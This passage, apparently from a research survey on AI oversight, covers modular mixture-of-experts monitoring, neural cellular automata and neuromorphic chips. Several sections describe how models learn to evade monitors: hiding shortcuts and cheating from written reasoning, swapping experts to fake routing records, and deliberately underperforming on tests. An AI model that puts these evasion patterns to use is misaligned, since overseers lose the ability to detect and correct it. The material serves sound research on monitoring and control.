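- A second router sends each token to one or more modules, each several layers deep. Some modules specialise in dangerous fields such as virology or cyberattacks, and at least one handles ordinary work.
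- An interpreter, also similar to an ordinary transformer, turns the modules' results into the output.

During training, labels on the data would determine which experts and modules run and which can change. Methods such as GRAM would limit leakage. Developers would do the same during reinforcement learning by labelling tasks. The usual load-balancing penalty would apply only among experts with the same label, because otherwise it would send unrelated tokens to the virology experts to balance the load. The earliest and latest layers might be exempt from forced routing so that their experts could specialise in grammar.

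The most distinctive part of the proposal is an alarm that would go off when modules for a dangerous skill and experts for deception were unusually active in the same task. Watts and Sokol expect the greatest danger when a model uses a dangerous skill in a long-term plan while trying to avoid detection. Either kind of activity can be harmless alone, as when a virologist's assistant uses the virology module all day or a model playing poker uses the deception experts. If the alarm went off, the monitor could disable a module, limit the model's tools, require permission for further steps or alert staff.

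The alarm would have to depend on how often the parts run together over a whole task. If the planning experts and the virology module each ran independently on 1% of tokens, both would run on about one token in every 10,000. An alarm triggered by a single coincidence would therefore go off repeatedly during long tasks.

Watts and Sokol would not confine refusals and other safety training to particular parts of a model in the same way. Safety behaviour that depends on a few experts is fragile because a change to those experts can disable it. *SAFEx* calls this dependence positional vulnerability.

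They propose five experiments. For each, the table gives the result they say would support the design and, in the last column, the result that would count against it.

| Question | Test | Supports the design | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does module activity reveal a capability when the model writes no reasoning? | Train a small modular transformer on artificial tasks, and compare the monitor with one that sees only outputs | The monitor catches clearly more, with tolerable false alarms | It catches no more, or flags too much harmless work |
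| Is the capability in its module? | Remove the module | The specialist skill gets worse and other skills survive | The skill survives, or other skills fail too |
| How much performance does the design cost? | Compare it with a standard MoE model that costs about as much to train or run | A small gap, ideally below 10% | A large gap that better versions don't close |
| Does the separation survive training that discourages use of the labelled expert? | Fine-tune with a penalty for routing to it | The skill gets worse | The skill moves elsewhere |
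| Can developers cheaply convert an existing model? | Copy part of a small open model, train it as a specialist, merge it back and repeat the other tests | The earlier results hold | They fail, though a model built this way from the start might still work |

Earlier experiments on removable modules mainly address the second question. Monitoring depends on a router choosing the virology module every time the model uses virology. GRAM's results don't show whether a router would do this, because in GRAM an operator turns the modules on and off.

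### Objections to the design

The most direct objection is that a model could use a capability without running the labelled module, because some of the knowledge has leaked into shared weights. Watts and Sokol reply that gradient routing has limited leakage in small models, and that developers could also penalise the other parts for doing well on dangerous subjects. They add that a model seeking reward would tend to use the module anyway, since it would do the job better than weaker knowledge elsewhere. This last argument is convincing for difficult work, but less so for a task that needs only a little of the knowledge, or for a model that has learned that using the module leads to interruption.

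They give a similar answer to the objection that dangerous skills can be built from harmless ones. They argue that, without further training, it would be much harder for a model to become good at chemical weapons using only general parts than using the relevant module. If it instead tried to learn the subject from the internet, a monitor of its tool calls might detect this. Both replies assume that the router detects the dangerous subject even when the model approaches it indirectly. The first experiment could test this assumption if its tasks included such cases.

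A "deception" expert would also run during harmless work. A model might use it to judge whether a web page is deceptive, write a villain's dialogue or explain a negotiation. Watts and Sokol accept that the signal from single experts could be ambiguous. They suggest recording patterns of normal and worrying activity in the finished model and relying on combinations of experts that are rare in harmless work. But some legitimate jobs require the combination they want to flag. Someone defending a bank's network has to use cybersecurity knowledge while predicting how an attacker will plan and hide an intrusion. The monitor would need to account for who the user is and what the task involves.

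Reinforcement learning could move capabilities out of their compartments, or change when the router uses them. As evidence of the second problem, *SafeMoE* reports that the routing of harmful inputs drifted significantly after fine-tuning, and proposes a penalty on this drift. Watts and Sokol would continue to freeze or mask the unlabelled parts during reinforcement learning, limit how far those parts can change, and occasionally train them to get worse at the dangerous subjects. They would rather prevent leakage than test for it during training, because a model might deliberately underperform on such tests. Even modest drift would require developers to recalibrate the alarm after each round of training.

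The final objection is that companies won't accept a less capable model. Watts and Sokol cite a penalty of about 6% for selective gradient masking and hope for something similar. But the penalty varies by subject. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, even the complete model was much weaker at biology than an ordinary one. A company that sells cybersecurity services might tolerate a small general loss but not a loss of that size in cybersecurity. Letting modules exchange information could reduce the penalty, but it would also make their activity harder to interpret, especially if they did so at every token.

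### Training against the monitor

Once a monitor works, developers may be tempted to use its alarms as a penalty in training. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why this can backfire. Suppose a model earns a reward $R_v$ by breaking a rule and $R_c$ by complying. If the monitor detects a violation with probability $q$ and the penalty is $P$, breaking the rule pays when

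$$R_v - qP > R_c$$

Let $R_v$ be 10, $R_c$ be 6 and $P$ be 20. At a detection rate of 50%, breaking the rule earns an average of 0, so complying is better. If the model learns to break the rule in a way that the monitor detects only 10% of the time, the average rises to 8, and training then rewards evasion more than compliance. Baum concludes that more training can make such a model less safe.

*CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, reports that adding a monitor of agents' written reasoning to the training reward made the agents more capable and better behaved when optimization was light. With heavier optimization, they learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.

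Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the answers that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

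If those features track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 per 100 initial shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

A routing record might resist this pressure better than text does. A model can act on a thought without writing it down, but it can't use knowledge held in only one module while avoiding that module. This protection disappears if another part of the model can do the same work. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives a simple case in which two experts produce identical outputs for an input and receive the same routing weight. Swapping one for the other changes the record but not the model's output. A penalty on using the labelled expert would favour this swap, and continued training could make it possible by teaching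 an unlabelled expert to do the same work. The fourth proposed experiment, which penalises use of the labelled expert, is therefore the most important test of whether the signal is hard to fake.

Watts and Sokol would therefore never penalise a model for setting off the monitor. They would allow penalties only for routing that doesn't match the data or task label. This is safer, but it trains the router only on labelled examples. Baum warns that a model which can distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow rules only during safety training. A router could similarly learn to use the virology module on text that looks like the labelled data and behave differently elsewhere.

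Routine decisions can also push models toward avoiding the monitor's alarm. Suppose an operator stops every task that sets off the alarm and later trains the next model on the tasks that finished. The new training data then contains only work that didn't set off the alarm, even though no one penalised alarms directly. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the monitor's decisions from influencing which examples enter training.

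## Neural cellular automata

A routing record shows which parts of a model ran, but not what they computed. Neural cellular automata make more of the computation visible, because the grid often has the same layout as the problem. When an automaton solves a maze, each cell represents one square, so a person can watch the solution form.

### How one step works

John von Neumann and others began studying cellular automata in the 1940s, and Conway's Game of Life made them widely known in the 1970s. People wrote the rules of these early automata by hand. Trying every possible rule soon becomes impractical. Spitznagel and Keuper point out that cells with only two states and a 3 by 3 neighbourhood allow $2^{512}$ rules.

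In 2020, Mordvintsev and colleagues replaced the handwritten rule with a small trained neural network. Their automaton grew a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell and repaired it after damage. Each cell held 16 numbers. Four gave its colour and opacity, and training determined how the cells used the other 12.

The maze automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues also has 16 numbers per cell. In each step, the following happens at every cell:

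1. The cell reads the states in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, including its own. Four learned filters combine them into 64 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns the 64 numbers into a proposed change to the cell's state.
3. A random draw decides whether the change takes effect. The cell applies it with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise keeps its old state.

With the random draw included, the update formula for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ becomes

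$$x_{i,j}^{(t+1)} = x_{i,j}^{(t)} + m_{i,j}^{(t)}\,\Delta x_{i,j}^{(t)}$$

where $x$ is the cell's state, $\Delta x$ is the proposed change, and the mask $m$ is 1 if the change applies and 0 if it doesn't. All the cells share the same 10,000 or so weights, so the automaton can run on a larger grid without any new ones.

With the random mask, cells don't have to update in unison. Sudoku automata trained without the mask also did worse on boards harder than those in training. Etcheverry and colleagues think that neighbours that always change at the same time are more likely to get stuck.

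Each training run applies the rule for 100 steps, compares the resulting grid with the solution, and backpropagates through the steps. The final grids go into a pool, and some later runs start from there, which trains the rule to continue long runs. Occasionally, the maze under a pooled grid is replaced with a different one, so the cells have to keep responding to the walls around them.

### What strictly local rules can solve

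Etcheverry and colleagues asked whether multi-step reasoning requires long-range connections. They trained their maze automaton for three minutes on mazes of 9 by 9 cells. It then solved all 1,000 test mazes of 201 by 201 cells, about 500 times the area.

They trained separate automata for other puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme consists of boards that force a solver to guess and backtrack, sometimes hundreds of times. ARC-AGI-1 gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The table's last column shows the best result among the models the team chose for comparison, none of which is strictly local in the same way.

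| Task | Weights | Steps per run | One run | Many runs | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 201 by 201 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 100% | – | 74.0% |
| Sudoku, harder than in training | 160,000 | 256 | 66.1% | 98.5% (2,048 runs) | 89.5% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 603,000 | 2,048 | 75.6% | 92.7% (512 runs) | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 3.5 million | 64 | 28.3% | 48.8% (3,264 runs) | 65.8% |

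Runs differ because the masks and starting states are random. For Sudoku, a program picks the run with the highest average confidence, which measures how closely each cell's output matches one of the digits. For ARC-AGI-1, it submits the two most common answers. The right answer was among the 64 most common for 60.3% of the tasks, so the vote missed some solutions the automaton had found.

In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained an automaton with a 3 by 3 neighbourhood on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. It connected the start to the goal in only 2.5% of the test mazes, and they concluded that purely local perception was insufficient. An automaton from Etcheverry and colleagues, with the same neighbourhood and slightly fewer weights, drew a valid path on the same set of mazes more than 98% of the time when a program chose the best of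 128 runs.

The size of the neighbourhood therefore can't explain the failure. The more likely cause is that the two teams trained their automata differently. Etcheverry and colleagues found that performance on larger mazes got worse when they trained without the noise and damage, or without the pool of earlier grids.

### A search that people can watch

At any step, a program can translate each cell's output numbers into the nearest symbol, such as "empty" or "path", and draw the result. In mazes, the drawings show a search in which marked cells spread along many corridors at once, and erasure then spreads back from the dead ends until only the solution is left. Etcheverry and colleagues call this a spatial "chain-of-thought" and compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method that explores all routes in parallel.

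Some of the 30 by 30 mazes have more than one solution. In one example, the automaton filled in the unambiguous stretches within 15 steps and settled on a valid route that was longer than necessary. It later switched to a shorter route, and finally to one of the shortest.

Etcheverry and colleagues compared their automaton with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which is fully connected. They used a reproduction because TRM's developers had not released their trained model. The automaton solved 790 of 1,000 mazes and TRM solved 787. TRM settled on its answers in about 3 steps, compared with 42 for the automaton, although each TRM step contains four rounds of internal updates. In the example the team shows, TRM reached the solution in two steps without drawing a route towards it.

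The visible search did not require extra arithmetic. A full run of the automaton on these mazes takes about 15 billion operations, compared with about 3.8 trillion for TRM. The drawback is time, because the steps have to happen one after another.

An operator who mapped the cell updates could see where work remained, even without understanding how the cells were doing it. In one test on the large mazes, Etcheverry and colleagues let confident cells update half as often as the others. The automaton then needed 29% more steps but 29% fewer cell updates in total. When the team erased circular patches of the grid halfway through a run, activity soon concentrated in the damaged patches and at the unfinished end of the search.

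### How much the picture leaves out

The drawings show only the part of each cell's state that carries the answer. The table gives the size of this part in four of the automata and the steps at which training compared it with the solution.

| Automaton | Numbers per cell | Numbers that carry the answer | Steps checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 201 by 201 | 16 | 2 | All 100 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 256 | 32 | The last of 96 |
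| ARC-AGI-1 | 512 | 32 | The last 16 of 64 |
| Sudoku drawn in pixels | 256 | 1 | All 1,024 |

Translating states into symbols can also make the display look more meaningful than it is. The program assigns each state the nearest symbol, however poor the match. A Sudoku display therefore always shows a digit or a blank in each cell, even if the underlying numbers are halfway between two digits or are being used for something else at that moment.

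When Etcheverry and colleagues trained an automaton on Sudoku-Extreme, they checked only the last step of each stretch so that it could explore freely before then. Training therefore did little to make the intermediate displays informative. On one of the hardest boards, the display showed an almost valid grid at step 60, more conflicts at step 116 and the solution at step 250. An observer can see that the automaton abandoned a near-solution, but not which cell started the change or what information led to it.

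The displays have not yet explained the automaton's mistakes either. It did worst on boards where a conventional solver needed between 6 and 16 backtracks, and better on boards where the solver needed more than 54. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that the constraints on the boards in the 6-to-16 range may be more entangled, but they don't trace this through the cells.

ARC-AGI-1 falls between the two. In a task that requires colouring grey shapes to match a pattern in the corner, a viewer can watch the colours spread from the pattern to the shapes on the display. This shows where the information travels, but not how the automaton recognised the pattern as the key. Many ARC tasks also have no source and destination for a viewer to follow.

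The pixel version of Sudoku is perhaps the most striking example, because the automaton has to read handwritten digits, solve the puzzle and draw the answer on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. It first redraws each clue as a standard version of the digit and fills the blanks with what looks like an average of all the digits. Later, some blanks show several overlapping digits, as if they were candidates, before one remains. These are the clearest pictures of partial guesses, but the automaton solved 87.8% of easy boards and only 18.9% of hard ones.

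The system also produces far too many intermediate states to watch. The 92.7% score on Sudoku-Extreme took 512 runs of 2,048 steps, or more than a million boards per puzzle. Watching only the run that supplied the answer would still mean watching 2,048 boards. For ARC-AGI-1, the answer comes from a vote among thousands of runs, so no single run accounts for it.

Researchers have only begun to study the hidden numbers. In *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) examined an automaton that classifies handwritten digits. Each cell has one number for the image, ten for the possible digits and five hidden ones. During a run, the numbers for the digits stayed nearly uniform across the grid, while the hidden ones varied strongly. Someone who watched only the readable numbers would have seen the cells' shared classification but little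 of the computation that produced it.

Some of the hidden numbers seemed to mark edges and crossings, and did so in much the same way when the digit was half the size. Guichard and Nichele also copied hidden states from a trained automaton into a new one that had seen only a few examples. This improved the new automaton's accuracy on all ten digits, even when the first had trained only on the digits 0 to 5. Another system can therefore use the information in the hidden numbers, but the idea that they mark edges and crossings comes mainly from looking at pictures. In *MetaLearnNCA* (2026), a more elaborate design, similar pictures of the hidden "reasoning" numbers looked chaotic.

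An experiment could test how much the maze search depends on the displayed numbers. The damage tests reset every number in a patch of cells, but a researcher could reset only the two displayed numbers in one run and only the 14 hidden ones in another. If the search continued undisturbed after the displayed numbers were reset but failed after the hidden ones were, the visible search would be a by-product of computation in the hidden numbers.

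### Information that does not come from neighbours

An observer who follows the signals between cells can still miss what directs them, such as the learned task description that every cell of the ARC-AGI-1 automaton holds. Etcheverry and colleagues gave one automaton a drawing of the letters "CA" with different task descriptions. Depending on the description, it filled the enclosed areas, the open areas or both. The local rule and the drawing stayed the same, so an observer could not have predicted from them alone what the automaton would do.

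The numbers in a description have no human-readable labels. Before each ARC task, the team fine-tunes the descriptions together with the automaton's weights on that task's examples. The cells also receive a learned code for the time. In training, it comes from a clock that all cells share, but when the automaton is in use, each cell counts its own updates.

*A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (Kalkhof, Ihm et al., 2026) applies a similar design to medical scans. Every cell receives the same short list of numbers, which specifies the organ to outline, so one automaton can outline a liver or a kidney in the same image. The team found the list for a new organ by running an evolutionary search on a single labelled scan. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the outlines scored 84.5% for 15 structures from training and 60.4% for six new ones. The shared list gives an overseer a convenient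 place to record or block a task, if someone has worked out what each list makes the automaton do.

Even the rule can contain information about places. In the Sudoku and ARC automata, each position on the grid has its own weights for combining its neighbours' states. For Sudoku-Extreme, that makes

$$81 \times 9 \times 16 = 11{,}664$$

weights that belong to particular positions, for 81 cells with 9 neighbours and 16 sets of weights each. This is only 2% of the total, but it can tell a cell where it is, and so which 3 by 3 box it belongs to. An inspector who had studied the rule at one cell would not know it everywhere. The maze automaton has no such weights, which is why it can run on a larger grid.

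Spitznagel and Keuper go further by letting each cell vary where it reads. Their adaptive automaton has three sets of nine reading points, which can move away from the usual neighbourhood. At every step, the cell's state and surroundings determine how far each point shifts and how much weight it gets. The automaton drew valid paths in 98.6% of the 30 by 30 mazes. It solved 87.8% of Sudoku boards with at least 55 blanks, while their strictly local version solved 78.2%.

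This design gives up the fixed limit on how fast information can spread, but it adds a record of where each cell read and with what strength, in the form of 81 numbers that the cell generates at each step. In Sudoku, most of the points a cell read from were in its own row, column or box, although these rules were not built into the automaton. An overseer could log the numbers to see which cells might have influenced one another, but the log, like a routing record, would not show what passed between them.

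### How cells reach a joint result

The parts of a system can coordinate globally even if they communicate only locally. Researchers have studied this since the 1990s with a task called density classification. A ring of cells starts with a random pattern of 0s and 1s. Every cell has to end up as 1 if most cells started as 1s, and as 0 otherwise. Counting the 1s across the whole ring would solve the task, but each cell can read only the cells near it.

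*The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, tested the obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority in its neighbourhood. Each cell read three neighbours on each side, and the rule failed every time because solid blocks of 0s and 1s formed and then froze. A cell at the edge of a block of 1s has four 1s in its neighbourhood, counting itself, and three 0s, so it stays 1. The adjacent cell across the border stays 0 for the same reason.

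Crutchfield and colleagues then searched for better rules with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful rules. According to *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, rules found this way typically classify about 80% of starting patterns correctly. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no single two-state rule can classify every pattern correctly on rings of every size.

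The best evolved rules use travelling signals, which Crutchfield and colleagues call particles. *Syntactic Autonomy* explains that these are the moving borders between regions with different patterns. They carry estimates of the local density around the ring, and a collision between two particles in effect compares their estimates. Distant parts of the ring can therefore influence each other, even though each cell reads only nearby cells.

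This case shows that a system can be fully visible and still hard to understand. Each cell holds a single bit and the whole rule fits in a table of 128 lines, but the researchers had to filter out the regular patterns before they could see the particles. Once they had described the particles and their collisions, they could explain how a rule worked and predict how accurate it would be. An overseer of a trained automaton would need to find a similar description, but for cells whose states have 16 to 512 numbers instead of one bit.

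A small amount of central control makes the task much easier. The cells classify every pattern correctly if they all follow one rule for about half as many steps as there are cells and then switch to a second rule. The first rule leaves a chequered pattern, interrupted only by blocks of whichever symbol was in the majority. The second is a local majority vote, which spreads those blocks around the ring. No single local rule can classify every pattern correctly, but this method needs something to count the steps and signal every cell to switch, so an overseer has reason to look for shared clocks as well as shared messages.

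### Cells that use different codes

Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, asked what happens when cells don't all use the same code. He trained an automaton on density classification with eight numbers per cell, one for the cell's vote and seven hidden ones for coordination. He then assigned a block of cells to a second "language". When a cell reads a neighbour from the other group, the neighbour's vote arrives with its sign reversed, and the hidden numbers pass through

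$$T(d) = (1-d)I + dM$$

Here $I$ leaves the numbers unchanged, $M$ shuffles them into a fixed different order, and $d$ sets the distance between the languages, from 0 (the same) to 1 (fully shuffled).

When 30% of the cells in a 50-cell ring were in the minority, agreement took longer as the distance grew, and accuracy fell modestly. Disagreement lingered at the border between the groups, but they mostly ended up close to the same answer. The delay increased with the size of the ring, and results were similar on a two-dimensional grid.

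Cells trained with a mixture of languages were more accurate, and the distance hardly affected them. Singh describes this as robustness to mismatches that the cells had not specifically seen, but the evidence for that is limited because training used the same shuffle as the tests and drew distances from the same range. The experiment does show that cells can learn to coordinate through a code that scrambles their messages. A designer therefore could not rely on different codes to keep two groups apart, especially if the groups had trained together.

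### A few altered cells

A small minority of cells can also change the output of the rest. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), researchers placed cells with a different rule in an automaton that classifies digits. The altered cells could make the whole grid settle on a wrong digit, sometimes when they made up only 1% of it. The other cells still followed their original rule, but they passed on the misleading signals. Most grids recovered once the researchers removed the altered cells.

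The automaton that grows a lizard was much harder to redirect than the one that classifies digits. The researchers suspect this is because its cells never have to change their target. Cells that classify digits must be able to change their classification when a distant part of the digit changes, so they depend more on distant signals.

Inspecting a sample of cells would be an unreliable defence. If 1% of the cells differ, an inspector who checks 50 at random has a 60% chance of missing them all. Locality allows a better check because a cell's next state depends only on nine current states, the known rule and the random mask. Each recorded change must therefore either be zero or match the change the rule gives. Anyone with the full record can test this cell by cell, which takes about 20,000 operations per cell for the maze automaton. The check would find a cell that breaks the rule, but not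 a fault in the rule itself.

The same researchers made the lizard grow without a tail by adjusting every cell's state at each step, without changing any weights. The tail grew back as soon as they stopped. Self-repair protects the automaton from accidental damage, but it can also undo an overseer's corrections to the cells' states. A lasting correction would probably have to change the rule or continue for as long as the automaton runs.

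### Language models and readable rules

Most of these automata work on small, tidy grids. *TextNCA* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a cellular automaton for language, a model with about 30 million weights. Each token reads only a window of recent tokens, and the model repeats the same update four times before moving to a wider window, from 8 tokens to 32 and then 128.

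Mittal and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. TextNCA scored 60.3. An ordinary six-layer transformer scored 52.8 and a twelve-layer one scored 44.7, though the twelve-layer model had almost twice as many weights. TextNCA also needed about twice as much computation per training step as the six-layer model, and with equal computation its score worsened to 70.6.

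Its locality is fairly loose. Four updates with each window give a reach of

$$1 + 4(7 + 31 + 127) = 661 \text{ tokens}$$

which is more than the 512 tokens the model reads at a time. By the end, any token can have influenced any later one. With only the 8-token window, a signal would need 73 updates to cross the text instead of the 12 that the model performs.

The widening windows also seem to matter more than the repeated rule. A transformer with similar windows but no repetition had a perplexity of 64.5, while reversing the order of TextNCA's windows raised its perplexity to 131.1. Mittal and colleagues present the model as a way to study these features, not as a rival to transformers. No strictly local automaton yet has language abilities anywhere near those of the models that most concern overseers.

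Some researchers nevertheless think automata could lead to readable networks. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) credits automata with a "native mechanistic interpretability". In the Game of Life, enthusiasts have built logic gates and whole computers out of gliders and other patterns. Cohen and Gilmore compare the starting grid to software and the lasting patterns to hardware, and argue that a person can read both directly from the grid.

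This is true of designed machines because the designer knows what each glider is for, but a learned automaton comes with no such plan. Knowing its rule is not enough either, since no general method can predict the long-run behaviour of even Rule 110, which has only eight lines. Crutchfield and colleagues had complete access to automata much simpler than today's, and they described decentralised systems as often hard to analyse and control.

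Cohen and Gilmore added a fixed rule modelled on the Game of Life to ordinary image classifiers. The rule strengthens or weakens each neuron's output according to the activity around it. The networks kept their learned long-range connections, so they were not pure automata. Their patterns of activity became smoother and lay more on the object than on the background, and they handled noisy images better but lost some accuracy on clean ones. Cohen and Gilmore had hoped to find laws that would describe a network without tracking every neuron, much as the gas laws describe a gas without tracking every molecule, but they have not found any yet.

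## Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips have a form of locality in the hardware, because each small processor keeps its own memory. Cellular automata instead restrict communication by a rule in software. The chips are designed this way to save energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fetching a byte from separate memory chips takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it on the chip. Storing weights where the chip uses them avoids most of these off-chip fetches, but it doesn't limit where the results can go.

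### Spiking neurons and the chips that run them

Many of these chips run spiking neural networks, in which a neuron stays silent until its input has built up enough to trigger a spike. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, describe the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In discrete steps, a simple form of it is

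$$v_i(t) = \lambda\, v_i(t-1)\,[1 - s_i(t-1)] + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t-1)$$

Here $v_i$ is neuron $i$'s running total, $\lambda$ is the fraction of it carried over to the next step, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $j$. The spike $s_i(t)$ is 1 if $v_i(t)$ has reached a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The square bracket resets the total after a spike.

Let $\lambda$ be 0.9 and $\theta$ be 1. If a neuron receives 0.4 at every step, its total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so it spikes on the third step and starts again. If it receives only 0.05, the total never exceeds 0.5 and the neuron never spikes. A neuron can therefore hold information about its past input without spiking.

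Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 neuromorphic cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 neurons. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) describes how the cores communicate. When a neuron fires, its core sends a message through routers to another core. The message can carry a whole number instead of just a spike. The receiving core multiplies the message's value by the stored weights and adds the results to its neurons' totals. The cores have no common clock, but they wait for one another at the end of each step.

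Some chips can also change their weights while they run. One rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Each update uses only information available at that connection, but the changed weight can affect the whole network.

### Why distance on the chip is not a barrier

The routers on a Loihi 2 chip form an 8 by 4 grid, with four cores attached to each router. A message travels horizontally and then vertically, so it crosses at most $7 + 3 = 10$ links between routers. The cores wait for the messages to arrive before starting the next step, so a core can send a signal to the opposite corner of the chip in a single step, unlike a cell in a cellular automaton, which can only affect its neighbours.

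Long routes take more time and energy, but packing busy neurons close together can cause congestion. Timcheck and colleagues ran a program for optimisation problems on Loihi 2 and compared the default layout, which fills the chip column by column, with a random one. The random layout was faster, especially on larger problems, because it spread traffic more evenly over the links.

Language models also need global communication. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, divided a model into 24 blocks and put each on its own chip. The model regularly rescales its activations by a sum over a whole layer, but each neuron on the chip can access only its own state. The team therefore added dedicated neurons that receive input from every neuron in the layer and, like the shared bus in the grid example, connect distant parts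 directly.

The links between the chips are narrower. Each chip passes the next a single vector of 1,024 numbers per token, or 16,384 bits at 16 bits each. This boundary comes from how the engineers divided the model, and they could have divided it differently. To guarantee it, an overseer would have to restrict the connections. That looks feasible on Loihi 2, because the cores' configuration specifies where their messages go, and software can read that configuration before the run.

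### Digital and analog devices

Digital chips such as Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2 store weights as exact numbers, so an operator can copy them without error. To repeat a run, the operator also needs the neurons' starting states, the inputs and the seeds for any random numbers. Loihi 2 has no common clock, so messages can arrive in a different order within a step, but this needn't prevent a repeat because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. On a design without synchronised steps, the operator would also need a record of when each message arrived.

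Abreu and colleagues found that a block of their model running on Loihi 2 closely matched a simulation on a graphics processor. If the match is close enough, researchers can study the model on conventional hardware with standard tools.

Analog devices store weights as physical quantities. A memristor, for example, is a component whose resistance depends on the voltages and currents previously applied to it. In a grid of memristors, each device multiplies its input voltage by its conductance to produce a current, and a shared wire adds the currents. But Sorrentino and colleagues list variation between devices, random switching and gradual drift as properties of memristors. Two chips programmed with the same weights can therefore behave differently.

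Small differences matter because a spike is all or nothing. In the example above, suppose the input weight drifts down by 8%, which lowers the input from 0.4 to 0.368. The neuron's total on the third step is then 0.997 instead of 1.084, and the spike comes a step late. That delay can change which other neurons fire.

Some designs even use drift to compute. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) describes a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that reconstructs the surface of the brain from scans. Its memristors drift predictably within a certain period, and the chip uses this drift for computation that would otherwise need digital circuits. To reproduce the computation, an inspector would need to know how the devices change over time as well as their values at one moment.

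One advantage of variation for oversight is that engineers can use it as a fingerprint to identify an individual chip. An inspector could then confirm that the chip in use is the one that passed the tests, even if nobody can make an exact copy of it.

### What an overseer could observe

A complete log of spike messages would show which neurons influenced which others, and when. It would need step numbers, because a neuron's silence also conveys information. It would not directly show input totals that stay below the firing threshold, or what any spike means.

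The main practical problem is getting the log off the chip. Abreu and colleagues report that Loihi 2 can send and receive at most 160 million messages a second. A chip with a million neurons could therefore export every spike only if its neurons averaged no more than 160 spikes a second, and at that rate there would be no room for ordinary traffic. Recording only the links between chips is much easier. In the 24-chip language model, the 23 links together carry about 47 kilobytes per token, or 2 megabytes a second when the model is generating text. This record omits the memory that each block carries from one token to the next, which stays inside the cores. An operator could save that memory between steps, but people can't readily interpret the numbers in it. On a digital chip, an operator who can repeat the run exactly doesn't need to log the messages.

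Each Loihi 2 core counts its operations, and developers can read the counters after a run to see which cores were busy, much as a routing record shows which experts ran in a mixture-of-experts model. The links between routers are harder to measure because messages take different paths and no simple counter covers them. Timcheck and colleagues instead predict the load on each link from the configuration, either by assuming that every neuron sends a message at every step or by scaling for average activity. This prediction would not reveal an unusual burst of messages, but comparing a core's counters with those from a repeat run might.

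**Stored weights.** If a digital chip's weights are fixed, the developer already has them on file. If the chip learns during use, an overseer has to reread them from time to time. Either way, the overseer gets the exact strength of every connection but still has to work out what the neurons represent. On an analog chip, every reading has some error, and the weight may drift afterwards.

A power meter is cheap and doesn't depend on the chip's own reports. The speed and energy figures for the 24-chip model imply that it draws about 17 watts while it generates text and 25 watts while it processes a prompt, so a meter could tell these activities apart. Sorrentino and colleagues explain that attackers can sometimes infer sensitive information from finer measurements of power, timing or electromagnetic emissions. An overseer could use the same signals. But a power reading for the whole chip is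 unlikely to identify the knowledge a model is using. It is better suited to checking that a chip is idle when it should be.

An independent meter also helps if the chip is compromised. The security survey covers malicious circuits hidden in hardware and faults induced by attackers, either of which could make counters and logs unreliable. According to the survey, studies of individual devices often report noise or robustness without specifying what an attacker knows or can reach, so they may be weak evidence of security in practice.

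### The case that regulators will miss these systems

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic systems don't fit current methods of regulation because they are harder to freeze, replicate and inspect. Auditors expect a finished model whose weights they can store and test. A neuromorphic system may keep learning from its surroundings, so the model auditors tested may no longer be the one in use. Tiny differences in weights can also change its behaviour, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

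They also argue that regulators who measure computation in floating-point operations will overlook such systems. Spiking chips add up events instead, often in whole numbers. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

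The table tests these claims for three kinds of system.

| Task | Digital, fixed weights | Digital, learning in use | Analog or memristor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stop between steps and save everything | The same, but learning must stay off | Stopping the input may not stop drift |
| Replicate | Exact copy | Exact copy of a saved state, which diverges if the inputs differ | Approximate copy |
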